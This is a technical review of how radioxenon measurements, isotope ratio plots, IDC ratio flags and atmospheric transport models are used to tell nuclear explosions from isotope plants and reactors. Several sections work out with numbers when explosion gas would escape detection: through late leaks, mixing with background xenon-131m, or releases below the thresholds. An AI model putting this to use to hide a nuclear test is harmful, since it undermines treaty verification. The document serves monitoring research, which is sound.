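F = 1 − (λ_I·e^(−λ_X·T) − λ_X·e^(−λ_I·T)) / (λ_I − λ_X)

Here λ_I and λ_X are the decay constants of the iodine and the xenon. After seven days, F is 0.53 for xenon-133 and 0.089 for xenon-131m. After a year it is practically 1 for both.

To turn these fractions into a ratio, one also needs the fission yields, meaning how many nuclei of each isotope fission eventually produces. Kalinowski and colleagues (2010), in *Discrimination of nuclear explosions against civilian sources based on atmospheric xenon isotopic activity ratios*, give a xenon-133/xenon-131m ratio of 890 for a uranium target irradiated for five days and then left for two. Working backwards, fission must produce about 174 nuclei of xenon-133 for each nucleus of xenon-131m. As a check, the same yields give 331 for a ten-day irradiation followed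 by five days of decay, and the published value is 330. The ratio at the end of irradiation is then:

- after a year: 174 × 1 / 1 = 174
- after a week: 174 × 0.526 / 0.0891 ≈ 1,030

An explosion makes all its iodine at once. With the same yields, the ratio one day later is about 2,500, close to the 2,410 that Liu and colleagues calculate. Gas from the week-long target is at about 870 after one day, so it lies between reactor fuel and an explosion. (Plutonium and fast neutrons change the yields somewhat, which this calculation ignores.)

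Once xenon is separated from its parent iodine, the ratio of xenon-133 to xenon-131m halves every 9.4 days, because xenon-133 decays faster. In xenon that escapes one day after an explosion, the ratio falls from 2,500 to 870 over the next two weeks. An analyst who does not know the age of the gas therefore cannot tell from this ratio alone whether it is two-week-old gas from an explosion or fresh gas from an isotope plant.

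The same problem affects every ratio with the shorter-lived isotope on top. A value too high for any reactor points to an explosion, but a low value doesn't rule one out, because the ratio in gas from an explosion eventually falls that low. According to *Discrimination of nuclear explosions*, ratios with xenon-135 on top fall to the level of steadily operating reactors in less than five days, and xenon-133m/xenon-133 takes six days.

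The ratios also vary among reactors. The same work compiled 340 sets of reported releases from European and American power plants, and their ratios ranged over several orders of magnitude. After a shutdown, the xenon-135 in the fuel rises briefly. A reactor with entirely fresh fuel resembles an isotope target for its first weeks because its fuel has been irradiated for no longer than the target has.

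### The four-isotope plot

To remove the dependence on age, Kalinowski and colleagues plotted xenon-135/xenon-133 on the vertical axis and xenon-133m/xenon-131m on the horizontal axis, both on logarithmic scales. As gas ages, both ratios fall, and its point moves down and to the left along a nearly straight path. A line parallel to that path can separate power reactors from explosions even when no one knows when the gas formed. Reactors lie above and to the left of the line because they have had time to build up xenon-131m, while explosions lie below and to the right.

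The rule screens out a sample as civil if

R(135/133) − σ₁ > 0.000001 × (R(133m/131m) + σ₂)^4.4388

where R is a measured ratio and σ₁ and σ₂ are the uncertainties of the two ratios. Subtracting one uncertainty and adding the other keeps doubtful samples on the explosion side. The table applies the rule without uncertainties. The explosion ratios come from Liu and colleagues and the target's horizontal ratio from *Discrimination of nuclear explosions*. The rest follows from the yields, with equal yields for xenon-135 and xenon-133.

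| Source | Xenon-133m/ xenon-131m | Height of the line there | Xenon-135/ xenon-133 | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel in steady operation | 5 | 0.0013 | at most 1 | Civil |
| Explosion, after 1 day | 155 | 5,300 | 7.9 | Explosion |
| Explosion, after 5 days | 56 | 57 | 0.009 | Explosion |
| Target irradiated for 5 days, 2 days later | 36 | 8 | 0.2 | Explosion |

The plot separates reactor fuel from explosions by a wide margin, but fresh gas from the isotope target falls on the same side as the explosions. A point on that side therefore means only that the sample needs further study. Kalinowski and colleagues did not fix the exact position of the line. Moving it up, away from the explosions, would reduce the number of missed tests but flag more civil samples as possible tests.

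The line is not exactly parallel to the path that xenon follows as it decays in the air. Its exponent of 4.4388 comes from a fit to xenon that stays with its iodine, while the half-lives give a slope of about 6.5 for xenon separated from its iodine. Civil samples therefore drift towards the line by a factor of about 1.7 a day. This rarely matters for power reactors, because gas that starts near the reactor values in the table would take about 12 days to cross the line, and its xenon-135 would be undetectable long before then.

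Kalinowski and colleagues tested the method on more than 1,800 air samples from Canada, Germany, France and Sweden. It worked very well when a sample contained all four isotopes. When xenon-135 was missing, a version using the other three isotopes still screened out three quarters of the samples. Without xenon-131m, the method did not work. Since none of the samples was known to contain xenon from a nuclear test, the results show how often the method avoids a false alarm but not how often it would miss an explosion.

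The evidence from real explosions is more limited and consists of 102 gas releases at the American test site in Nevada, between 31.5 hours and 24.5 days after the detonation. The measured ratios agreed well with the calculations, but the records rarely include xenon-131m, so the horizontal position of explosions on the plot comes mostly from calculation. All 102 releases came from operations such as ventilating tunnels and drilling for samples. Gas that seeps through rock from a well-sealed test may have a different composition.

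### How strong a plume has to be

A station can seldom measure all four isotopes, and the ratios from Liu and colleagues show why. Five days after an explosion, xenon-133m has 3 per cent of the activity of xenon-133, xenon-135 has 0.9 per cent and xenon-131m has 0.05 per cent. Suppose that a station can detect 0.2 mBq/m³ of any isotope, about the best that manufacturers claim. The air would have to contain at least this much xenon-133 for the station to detect the others:

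- xenon-133m: 7 mBq/m³
- xenon-135: 21 mBq/m³
- xenon-131m: 370 mBq/m³

A plume with 1 mBq/m³ of xenon-133 would give a clear detection of that isotope but no isotope ratio. Only an exceptionally strong plume would contain enough xenon of its own to be placed on the four-isotope plot.

Keller recommends that analysts also use plots without xenon-131m, since it is so often missing from the data. But xenon-131m is the isotope that best separates long irradiation from short, and the combination without it failed in the test on air samples. These plots are therefore better for adding detail to a case than for settling one.

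Another option, which Postelt's algorithm also uses, is to substitute the minimum detectable concentration for the missing isotope's value. If xenon-131m or xenon-135 is missing, the true point on the four-isotope plot lies further towards the explosions, so the substitution can confirm that a sample belongs on the explosion side but cannot rule it out. If xenon-133m is missing, the true point lies further to the left, away from the explosions, so the substitution can rule out the explosion side but cannot confirm it.

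### Late leaks and gas that has left its iodine

In an underground explosion, the ratio also depends on when the xenon separates from the iodine that decays into it. The heat melts rock around the cavity, and the melt collects at the bottom. As the cavity cools, much of the iodine condenses into the melt while the xenon remains a gas. Xenon that forms later in the melt may stay there or diffuse back into the cavity. The gas that leaks out can therefore contain anywhere from none to all of the xenon that forms after the iodine condenses.

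The figures from Liu and colleagues fall at the rate expected if the xenon separates from its iodine about one day after the explosion. The last column below, calculated from the yields derived above, shows what happens if the xenon and iodine stay together.

| Days after the explosion | Xenon-133/xenon-131m, separated early | Xenon-133/xenon-131m, kept with the iodine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,840 | 780 |
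| 10 | 1,240 | 300 |
| 20 | 634 | 80 |

If the gas stays with its iodine for 20 days and then leaks, its ratio is less than half that of steady reactor fuel. No xenon-135 remains by then, so the four-isotope plot cannot be used, and the ratio that can still be measured makes the explosion look like an ordinary civil source. Xenon of different ages can also mix in a tunnel before it escapes, which further complicates the analysis. A late leak of this kind may explain xenon found in Japan more than 50 days after North Korea's 2013 test.

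### Mixing, and the dispute over isotope plants

Kalinowski, Auer and colleagues (2025), in *New insights into isotopic activity ratios of discharges from nuclear facilities*, examined stack data from two isotope plants and found that the points always fell on the civil side of the plot. This contradicts calculations that put fresh target gas on the explosion side. Older samples from Ottawa also stayed on the civil side, although the Chalk River plant was nearby.

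Kalinowski, Auer and colleagues simulated five possible reasons. Three involved gas or iodine that decays or accumulates in the plant's retention system, and each moved the isotope ratios in the right direction but not far enough. The other two mixed a fresh release with older material, either decayed xenon or the decay products of stored iodine, and only mixing reproduced the full spread of the measurements.

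Fresh gas from the five-day target has a xenon-133m/xenon-131m ratio of 36. Suppose it mixes with old gas retained at the plant, which contains nine times as much xenon-131m and almost none of the other three isotopes. The ratio in the mixture drops to 3.6. Because of the exponent in the rule, this tenfold drop lowers the line by a factor of 27,000, from 8 to 0.0003. The xenon-135/xenon-133 ratio is still 0.2, which was below the line before mixing and is now far above it, on the civil side.

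This result is encouraging for the monitoring network, but it covers only two plants and depends on how each one stores its gas. In the abstract of the same talk, Friese, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) say that the releases differ from explosion gas whenever xenon-131m is present. But distant stations often cannot measure that isotope, and then the old gas in the mixture no longer helps the analyst tell the two apart.

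Research reactors may be harder to recognize. Hoffman and Berg examined samples taken in Ottawa after Chalk River had stopped producing isotopes but while its reactor was still running. Many fell on the explosion side of both three-isotope and four-isotope plots, and they conclude that screening by ratios alone would produce many false positives. Isotope production may have supplied most of the old xenon-131m in the earlier Ottawa samples, which would explain the change.

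Part of the result may come from the measurement, though. To obtain enough data, Hoffman and Berg estimated xenon-131m from the X-rays left over after the fit for xenon-133m. As in the IDC's fit for SPALAX, overestimating xenon-133m leaves too little xenon-131m, which here moves the point towards the explosion region. The question also matters outside Canada because, by their count, 124 high-flux research reactors are in operation or temporary shutdown worldwide.

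Mixing can also hide an explosion. A strong plume that arrives five days after a test with 25 mBq/m³ of xenon-133 also contains 0.76 mBq/m³ of xenon-133m, 0.23 of xenon-135 and only 0.014 of xenon-131m. If the air at the station already contains 0.3 mBq/m³ of old xenon-131m, the horizontal ratio (xenon-133m/xenon-131m) falls from 56 to 2.4 and the line drops to 0.00005. The sample's xenon-135/xenon-133 ratio of 0.009 is well above the line, so the rule classes the explosion as civil even though all four isotopes are measurable. To reverse the result, the analyst would have to know that at least 0.22 of the 0.31 mBq/m³ of xenon-131m was there before the plume arrived. Kalinowski and colleagues therefore regard the local xenon-131m background as essential information, and their method assumes that the xenon in a sample comes from a single source.

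### The data centre's ratio flags

The IDC's reports use a simpler check. Software compares four ratios with fixed thresholds and adds a flag to the report if a ratio is too high. Liu and colleagues reviewed these thresholds in 2024 and proposed new ones. The table compares the existing and proposed thresholds with the explosion ratios from their paper and with the target and reactor values used above.

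| Ratio | Current flag | Proposed flag | Explosion, 1 day | Explosion, 5 days | Explosion, 10 days | Isotope target, 2 days | Steady reactor fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135/xenon-133 | above 5 | above 1 | 7.9 | 0.009 | practically 0 | 0.2 | at most 1 |
| Xenon-133m/xenon-133 | above 0.3 | above 0.01 | 0.065 | 0.030 | 0.011 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Xenon-133m/xenon-131m | above 2 | above 10 | 155 | 56 | 13 | 36 | 5 |
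| Xenon-133/xenon-131m | above 1,000 | above 500 | 2,410 | 1,840 | 1,240 | 890 | 174 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the first two current thresholds do not work because a plume usually takes a day or more to reach a station. By then the xenon-133m/xenon-133 ratio is far below 0.3, and the xenon-135/xenon-133 ratio falls below 5 before the end of the second day. They based the new thresholds on about five half-lives of the shorter-lived isotope in each ratio, which is roughly 2 days for xenon-135, 10 for xenon-133m and 20 for xenon-133.

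In a sample containing xenon-133 and xenon-133m from an explosion five days earlier, the ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-133 is 0.03. This is a tenth of the current threshold, so the report does not flag it. It is three times the proposed threshold of 0.01, so the new flag could appear. But the software compares the threshold with the lower limit of the ratio's 95 per cent interval, which exceeds 0.01 only if the ratio is known to within about a third. A station reaches this precision roughly when xenon-133m is at its minimum detectable concentration, which requires about 7 mBq/m³ of xenon-133. The lower threshold would therefore make no difference for a weaker plume.

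The gain also brings more false alarms, which the comparison with explosions alone does not show. In steady reactor fuel, xenon-133m/xenon-133 is about 0.03, the same as in the five-day-old explosion gas. Reactor gas would remain above the proposed threshold for almost six days after leaving the fuel, if the station could measure its xenon-133m. Fresh gas from the isotope target exceeds one of the current thresholds and three of the proposed ones. By contrast, raising the xenon-133m/xenon-131m threshold from 2 to 10 reduces false alarms by excluding steady reactor fuel, and still includes an explosion for about 11 days.

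At the Charlottesville station between 2014 and 2023, more than 5 per cent of the measured xenon-135/xenon-133 ratios were above 5, and therefore also above 1. For xenon-133m/xenon-131m, more than 5 per cent of the ratios exceeded the current threshold, but fewer than 5 per cent exceeded the proposed one. All the points on the four-isotope plot were nevertheless in the civil domain. A xenon-135 flag at this station therefore mostly indicates recent fission in a reactor, and the proposed threshold would not reduce the number of such flags.

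The fourth ratio, xenon-133/xenon-131m, was different, with 95 per cent of the values at Charlottesville below about 30, far below both 500 and 1,000. Explosion gas would stay above a threshold of 30, chosen for that station, for about two months if the xenon separated from its iodine early, or about one month if it stayed with the iodine. It would stay above a fixed threshold of 500 for a little over three weeks at best. Liu and colleagues suggest deriving thresholds from each station's own background, with a false positive rate of 5 per cent, but say this needs more investigation. The approach would also share a weakness of Level C, since a station close to an isotope plant would have a higher threshold.

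Gordon, Gheddou and colleagues (2023) describe a fuller test in *Evaluation of Radioxenon Isotopic Ratio Flags and Possible Optimizations*. They calculated the four ratios for about 35,000 station samples and compared 18 ways of setting thresholds, combining two methods for handling uncertainty, three confidence intervals and three false positive rates. They then added xenon from a hypothetical explosion to real samples and counted how often each threshold detected it. This design measures missed explosions as well as false alarms, and it accounts for mixing with background xenon. The abstract gives no detection rates.

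It is unclear whether the IDC has adopted the 2024 proposal. Liu and colleagues present it as a suggestion, and their paper does not necessarily reflect the CTBTO's views. In September 2025, Friese and colleagues compared releases from isotope plants and power stations with the thresholds that the IDC applies, but their abstract does not give the values.

### Bayesian limits and the probability of a source

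The limits used for the flags come from a Bayesian calculation, which combines a measurement with what the analyst knew beforehand. The simplest prior knowledge is that a concentration cannot be negative. Suppose a station measures 2 mBq/m³ of xenon-133, with negligible uncertainty, and 0.10 ± 0.10 mBq/m³ of xenon-133m. The ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-133 is 0.05, and its ordinary 95 per cent interval runs from −0.05 to 0.15, which includes impossible negative values. Excluding negative concentrations changes the interval to 0.004 to 0.15. The lower limit is below 0.01, so neither the current nor the proposed threshold would produce a flag.

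This interval describes the ratio in the air, not the probability that the xenon came from an explosion. Calculating that probability requires a second kind of prior knowledge, which is how common each source is. The calculation multiplies the prior odds of an explosion by how many times more often explosions produce such a ratio than civil sources do. If one sample in 10,000 contained xenon from a test, and the measured ratio were 50 times as common in gas from explosions as in gas from civil sources, the odds of an explosion would still be only about 1 to 200.

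Keller considers the ability to use all available prior information an advantage of Bayesian methods. But that information is poor for nuclear tests, because nobody knows how often a state might test in secret. Two governments could start from very different prior odds and reach different conclusions about the same sample. Publishing how strongly the isotope ratio favours one source over another would let each government apply its own odds.

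### Classifiers and three-dimensional plots

A machine-learning classifier can learn a boundary of any shape from labelled examples, not just a straight line. Keller describes an early experiment by Stocki and colleagues (2010), who trained and tested neural networks, decision trees, support vector machines and two other kinds of classifier on simulated concentrations of the four isotopes. The classifiers did better than simple linear boundaries when the xenon background was high. Keller adds that further work would be needed to show that they can tell isotope plants from explosions or handle samples without xenon-131m, the two cases in which the four-isotope plot works least well.

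Simulated data also limit what such a result can prove. For about 15 years, researchers relied on simulations of isotope plants that left out the mixing of old and fresh gas, which put the plants on the wrong side of the line. A classifier trained on those simulations could score well on more simulated samples and still misclassify gas from a real plant. The measured stack data now provide better civil examples, but there is no comparable set of four-isotope measurements for explosions, so those examples still have to be calculated.

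*Nuclear event source type characterization with three-dimensional spatial analysis of radioxenon isotopic activity ratios* (Yamba, 2025) instead extends the plot to three ratios. The method requires at least three isotopes from the same sample and, like the four-isotope plot, does not require the time of the event. On logarithmic axes, decay moves every point in the same direction, so viewing the plot along that direction shows differences between sources without the effect of age. The third axis adds information only if the station detects all four isotopes, because with three isotopes any two ratios determine the third. The weakest isotopes are the most likely to be missing.

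### Other isotopes of xenon, and argon-37

Some civil sources release isotopes that fission hardly produces. During tests of a Xenon International system in Knoxville, Tennessee, researchers observed xenon-125, xenon-127 and xenon-129m, along with signs of xenon-122. *Radioxenon Signals from a Nuclear Explosion and Alternative Background Sources* (Foxe, Bowyer and colleagues, 2023) investigates spallation neutron sources as one possible origin and presents a model to predict how much of these isotopes such a source produces relative to the usual four. The proportions depend on the target material, the beam energy and how the facility treats its waste gas.

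Xenon-125 can also come from the production of iodine-125 for medicine, in which operators irradiate natural xenon. Kalinowski and colleagues calculated that gas from this process would fall on the explosion side of the plot that omits xenon-131m, so detecting xenon-125 could prevent a false alarm. It would show that a civil source had contributed some of the xenon in the sample, but not all of it. The absence of xenon-125 would be only weak evidence against a civil source, because an ordinary molybdenum plant obtains its xenon from fission and need not release any xenon-125.

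Argon-37 could provide evidence of an underground explosion, because neutrons from the explosion produce it when they strike calcium in the rock. Its half-life is 35 days, so 67 per cent of it remains after 20 days, compared with 7 per cent of the xenon-133. This makes it especially useful when gas leaks late. Kirchner, Gerfen and colleagues (2020), in *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle*, asked whether argon-37 from power reactors would create a new background problem.

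In a model of a large German pressurized water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, argon-37 came from argon dissolved in the cooling water, traces of calcium in the fuel, and the air and concrete around the reactor. Even at moderate distances, the calculated concentrations from routine operation were far below the natural background produced by cosmic rays. The one exception was a restart in which the operators forgot to switch on the system that removes gas from the cooling water.

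Kirchner and colleagues suggest recognizing such a release by its argon-41, which an underground explosion would not emit in the same proportion. But argon-41 has a half-life of 1.83 hours, so only about 0.01 per cent is left after a day. It would be useful evidence close to the reactor or in the reactor's own records, but a distant station would probably detect none. The study also leaves open how much argon-37 comes from isotope plants and research reactors, which cause most of the trouble with xenon.

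The IMS does not measure argon-37. Its measurement is planned for on-site inspections, which cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. Until then, an analyst with an ambiguous ratio has to look for further evidence in weather data and the release records of known plants.

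## Tracing a detection to a known plant with weather models and stack data

Isotope ratios seldom identify the source of a weak sample, because the station usually measures only xenon-133. An analyst can still check whether known plants account for the amount detected. This requires knowing how much xenon each plant released and when, and how much of it the wind carried to the station. Operators can measure the release in the plant's chimney, or stack. Analysts estimate how much reached the station with atmospheric transport modelling, which uses weather data to calculate where a parcel of air came from or will go, and how much it mixes with other air on the way.

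### From a release to a concentration

Weather services divide the atmosphere into a grid of cells and estimate the wind and temperature in each cell every few hours. FLEXPART, the program the IDC uses, follows many imaginary particles through these winds. At each step, a particle moves with the wind in its cell, plus a small random distance that represents turbulence. Particles that start together drift apart, and the fraction of them in the air around a station shows how dilute the release has become.

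The program can run forward or backward in time. A forward run starts at a plant and shows where its xenon goes. A backward run starts at the station, with particles spread over the hours when the station collected the sample, and follows the winds back. If many particles pass close to the ground at some place and hour, a release there at that hour would have contributed a lot to the sample. One backward run covers every possible source of a sample, which is what an analyst with an unexplained detection needs.

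Liu and colleagues write the result as

C = S × M

where C is the concentration at the station, S the activity released, and M the dilution factor for that place and time. If a plant releases 10¹³ Bq and M is 10⁻¹⁶ per cubic metre, the station should measure 10⁻³ Bq/m³, or 1 mBq/m³. The IDC leaves radioactive decay out of M and applies it afterwards, so one run serves all four isotopes. After a two-day journey 77 per cent of the xenon-133 remains, and the predicted concentration is 0.77 mBq/m³.

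A sample usually contains xenon from several days and several plants. The analyst multiplies each release by its own dilution factor and adds up the results:

C = S₁M₁ + S₂M₂ + S₃M₃ + …

### What remains after subtracting the known plants

The example below uses invented numbers for one sample. The dilution factors already include decay.

| Source | Release (Bq) | Dilution factor (per m³) | Contribution (mBq/m³) |
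|---|---|---|---|
| Isotope plant, Monday | 1 × 10¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.2 |
| Isotope plant, Tuesday | 6 × 10¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.0 |
| Isotope plant, Wednesday | 0.5 × 10¹² | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.2 |
| Nearby power reactors | 0.2 × 10¹² | 10 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 3.6 |

Suppose the station measured 5.0 ± 0.5 mBq/m³. Known sources account for an estimated 3.6 mBq/m³, which leaves 1.4 mBq/m³ unexplained. Whether that difference matters depends on how accurate the estimate is.

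If the calculation is uncertain by 10 per cent, or 0.36 mBq/m³, the uncertainty of the difference is √(0.5² + 0.36²) = 0.62 mBq/m³. The difference is 2.3 times that, so the known sources probably do not explain the whole sample. If the calculation is uncertain by 40 per cent, the uncertainty of the difference rises to 1.5 mBq/m³, which is larger than the difference itself, and the analyst has no reason to look for another source.

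The larger figure is realistic. *International Challenge to Predict the Impact of Radioxenon Releases* (Eslinger, Bowyer and colleagues, 2016), the first international test of such calculations, found that a combination of models could predict the high concentrations at a station 376 kilometres from the plant to within 40 per cent. Individual models varied more.

The same arithmetic gives the release a test would need to stand out. With a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the unexplained part must exceed 1.645 times its uncertainty, a threshold of 1.0 mBq/m³ with the better model and 2.5 mBq/m³ with the poorer one. If the dilution factor for the test site is 10⁻¹⁶, these thresholds correspond to releases of 10¹³ and 2.5 × 10¹³ Bq. A well-contained 1,000-tonne explosion might leak about the smaller amount, so it would have an even chance of standing out with the better model but would usually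 be missed with the poorer one.

Eslinger and colleagues doubt that simulated peaks are always accurate enough to subtract from the measurements, and suggest comparing the timing instead. If the simulated plant contribution rises when the measured concentration does, the plant may explain the peak even if the amounts disagree. This method tolerates errors in the predicted amount, but it would also attribute xenon from a nuclear test to the plant if it arrived with the plant's plume.

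### Three modelling challenges

Researchers have held three exercises to test how well models reproduce the xenon from known plants. Eslinger and colleagues describe the first, held in 2015. *International challenge to model the long-range transport of radioxenon* (Maurer, Baré and colleagues, 2018) describes the second, and *Third international challenge to model the medium- to long-range transport of radioxenon* (Maurer, Galmarini and colleagues, 2022) describes the third.

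| | First, 2015 | Second, 2016 | Third, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with stack data | Fleurus | Lucas Heights | Fleurus and Chalk River |
| Period simulated | 10 November to 8 December 2013 | 11 May to 10 June 2013 | June to November 2014, or at least July to September |
| Finest release data | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 day |
| Stations | Schauinsland | Melbourne, Darwin, Chatham Islands, Tahiti, Rio de Janeiro, Tristan da Cunha | Schauinsland, Stockholm, St. John's, Charlottesville |
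| Teams | 13 participants, 26 submissions | 17 organizations, 97 simulations | 14 organizations |

The organizers of the first challenge combined four measures into a score:

- R, the correlation coefficient, shows whether the predictions rise and fall with the measurements.
- FB, the fractional bias, is twice the difference between the average prediction and the average measurement, divided by their sum.
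- F5 is the share of predictions within a factor of five of the measurement.
- KS, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of predicted and measured values, regardless of the day on which they occurred.

The score, called the rank, is R² + (1 − |FB|/2) + F5 + (1 − KS). It runs from 0 for a useless model to 4 for a perfect one. A model can have a fairly high rank and still be too inaccurate for subtraction. If a station measures 1 mBq/m³, F5 counts any prediction between 0.2 and 5 mBq/m³ as a success, and predicting a plume on the wrong day does not affect KS.

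### Strong peaks and weak background

The organizers of the first challenge gave the participants Fleurus's releases but asked them not to look at the station's measurements until they had finished. Each participant chose a transport model and weather data. The station recorded five peaks, and most of the simulations also produced five. Some submissions matched the highest measured concentrations to within 15 per cent.

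Eslinger and colleagues then averaged the submissions in every possible combination and selected the combinations closest to the measurements. The best pair had a lower mean square error than any single submission. But the organizers chose that pair in hindsight, which an analyst with a new detection cannot do because nobody knows how much of the xenon came from the plant. The 40 per cent accuracy also comes from a combination chosen in hindsight, so it may be optimistic for a new case.

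None of the submissions based only on Fleurus predicted the low concentrations well. On several days nearly all of their predictions were too low, evidently because the air contained xenon from other sources. One transport calculation indicated that Chalk River, across the Atlantic, could have influenced 18 of the 30 samples.

The highest-ranked single submission included average releases from other isotope plants and power reactors. Schoeppner, Kalinowski and Kusmierczyk-Michulec (2017), in *Influence of Small-Scale Radioxenon Sources on the Background Levels*, used the same case to compare simulations with and without these weaker sources:

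| | Fleurus only | With weaker sources |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Predictions within a factor of five | 23% | 69% |
| Fractional bias | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| KS | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Rank | 2.25 | 3.15 |

The large improvement came from the low concentrations, and constant annual estimates for the weaker sources were enough to produce it. However, the fractional bias rose from 0.25 to 0.39, which means that the average prediction went from 29 per cent too high to 48 per cent too high. The rank still rose because the other measures improved by more than the bias worsened. For an analyst who wants to subtract the plants' contribution, a prediction that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low, because the analyst may attribute xenon from a test to the plants.

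### How a model misses a plume

The second challenge covered distances from 680 to about 17,000 kilometres. The organizers did not share the plant's release figures. Participants calculated the effect of a standard release in each time interval, and the organizers multiplied the results by the actual releases, so nobody could adjust a model to fit.

Distance was a poor guide to accuracy. In Tahiti, more than 6,000 kilometres from Lucas Heights, every simulation predicted the main plume's arrival at the right time, and the median predicted concentration was off by at most about 50 per cent. On Tristan da Cunha, some 17,000 kilometres away, the timing was also right, but the median was about 75 per cent too low, and all but one of the simulations predicted concentrations below the station's detection limit.

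At Melbourne, the closest station, only one sample contained a detectable amount, 3.6 mBq/m³. In most simulations, the plume arrived there 12 hours too early. One of them predicted that sample correctly but also predicted 5.7 mBq/m³ in the sample before it, in which the station detected nothing above its limit of about 0.2 mBq/m³.

The likely cause was an error in the simulated vertical mixing. In the same simulation, the air about 1,000 metres above Melbourne contained more than 20 mBq/m³. A weather balloon had found inversions, layers of air that hinder mixing because they get warmer with height, but the models' weather data did not include them. The simulated xenon therefore mixed down to the station, while the real plume probably passed overhead. At Schauinsland, horizontal errors caused similar problems. The strongest part of the plume often bypassed the station, and because a plume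 has sharp edges, a small error in wind direction can turn a high prediction into a low one.

The best-scoring models also differed between the two challenges. Submissions that used HYSPLIT, another widely used particle model, scored worse than FLEXPART submissions in the first and slightly better in the second. Most teams combined each model with its own kind of weather data, so the organizers could not tell whether the transport model or the weather data caused the difference in scores.

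Running many models does not solve the problem if they share the same errors. In the third challenge, Maurer and colleagues had 26 to 28 simulations for each station but found that they contained only about as much independent information as three or four. Many used the same transport program or weather data. If 20 such simulations all link a sample to a plant, the evidence is much weaker than if 20 independent ones did. Maurer and colleagues suggest instead running one model with a set of deliberately varied weather inputs, which shows directly how much an error in the wind changes the result.

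All three challenges tested how well models predict xenon from plants, but did not measure how often an analyst would recognize a nuclear test among the plant releases. Measuring that requires samples with a known explosion signal added, as in Gordon and colleagues' experiment on ratio flags.

### Why releases come in pulses

The Lucas Heights data from the second challenge show why an annual average can be misleading. The plant typically released about 5.5 × 10¹⁰ Bq of xenon-133 an hour. Between 9:00 and 10:00 UTC on 29 May 2013, it released 3.67 × 10¹³ Bq, which is about 670 times the typical hourly amount and as much as the plant released in 19 days on average.

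Maurer and colleagues trace such peaks to particular steps in production. Operators moved solutions through vacuum lines, and some peaks occurred when they needed more vacuum and emptied a buffer tank, releasing any gas in it. Other peaks occurred when they regenerated a device that removed hydrogen. Gas from dissolving the targets caused only small emissions because the plant stored it in tanks for about seven weeks, but the plant had no large carbon beds to slow and smooth the other releases.

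The main peaks in Tahiti, on the Chatham Islands and on Tristan da Cunha all came from that one hour. An analyst who spread the plant's annual total evenly over the year would have estimated only about a twentieth of what it released that day, so most of the xenon at all three stations would have seemed to have no source.

The worked example shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose the analyst knows only the plant's average daily release, 1.5 × 10¹² Bq. The three days then contribute 0.3, 0.75 and 0.6 mBq/m³, and adding the reactors' contribution gives a total of 1.85 mBq/m³ instead of 3.6. The unexplained part of the same sample grows from 1.4 to 3.15 mBq/m³.

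### What better release data changed

Release data with finer time resolution did not consistently make the simulations more accurate. In the first challenge, simulations with 15-minute data scored best, but those with three-hour data beat those with one-hour data. In the second, simulations with hourly releases were no more accurate overall than those with daily ones. The stations' long collection times blur the detail, so the newer systems, which collect for shorter periods, may benefit more from fine release data.

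The third challenge compared daily stack data with annual averages. Surprisingly, the averages did about as well over all valid samples, with a median rank of 2.51 compared with 2.32 for stack data. When Maurer and colleagues considered only samples in which Fleurus or Chalk River supplied at least half of the xenon, stack data improved the scores by about 10 per cent, though the improvement ranged from almost nothing to 14 per cent depending on how they selected the samples. Adding the other emitters raised the scores by 18 per cent.

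Several things can explain this. The samples traced in detail contained xenon from two to eight days of releases, so high and low days partly cancelled out. At the two European stations, Fleurus supplied on average less than 40 per cent of the simulated xenon, and better data on one plant cannot correct errors in the rest. An error in the modelled wind can also make accurate release data look bad. If a real pulse arrives a day late in the simulation, the model misses the peak on one day and predicts a false one on the next. Assuming a steady release avoids the false peak.

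An average score also doesn't show what matters for a particular sample. The table shows six samples from Charlottesville in 2014, in mBq/m³. Maurer and colleagues chose them because the release from Chalk River had been unusually high or low, so the difference is greatest in these samples.

| Start of sample | Measured | Predicted from daily stack data | Predicted from annual averages |
|---|---|---|---|
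| 20 June | 5.63 | 4.95 | 3.71 |
| 2 August | 18.51 | 4.01 | 1.16 |
| 20 August | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 1 October | 4.80 | 7.52 | 3.28 |
| 14 October | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 2 November | 0.53 | 1.24 | 21.06 |

(Both predictions include the other known emitters, for which only averages were available.)

For 2 November, the annual average gives a prediction 40 times too high. If a test had added 10 mBq/m³ to that sample, an analyst using averages would have concluded that the plant could easily explain it. With stack data, the same addition would have stood out.

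Even with stack data, the prediction for 2 August falls 14.5 mBq/m³ short of the measurement, and that gap is far larger than the total xenon in most samples. Chalk River was by far the strongest emitter in the region, so a transport error is a more plausible explanation than a nuclear test. On 1 October the prediction exceeds the measurement. Chalk River's predicted contribution alone, 6.85 mBq/m³, was already too high, so the model must have carried too much of the plume to the station. Good release data make such transport errors visible because the analyst can no longer attribute the mismatch to the release figures.

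The value of stack data also depends on where the station is. Maurer and colleagues cite a one-year simulation by Generoso and colleagues (2022), in which stack data from Fleurus clearly improved the results for Paris, 250 kilometres away, but made no difference at 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres or more. The Southern Hemisphere has fewer emitters, so a single strong release can remain recognizable much farther away, as one did in Tahiti.

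### Stack monitoring and STAX

Through a project called STAX (Source Term Analysis of Xenon), Pacific Northwest National Laboratory works with US government departments to install detectors in the stacks of isotope plants. According to NEI Magazine, the Fleurus plant installed the first, and Lucas Heights followed in October 2018. The laboratory planned to add more around the world. The detectors are slightly modified commercial devices that send their data confidentially to a central database for analysis and screening.

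A detector measures the concentration of xenon in the stack, and multiplying this by the air flow gives the release. At Fleurus the flow is about 80,000 cubic metres an hour, or 20,000 in 15 minutes. If the air contains 10⁶ Bq/m³, the plant releases 2 × 10¹⁰ Bq in that time. In the data for the first challenge, the concentration was uncertain by about 10 per cent, but nobody had estimated the uncertainty of the flow. An uncertainty of up to 20 per cent in daily releases proved acceptable for the purpose of the second challenge, because errors in the weather and transport models were usually larger.

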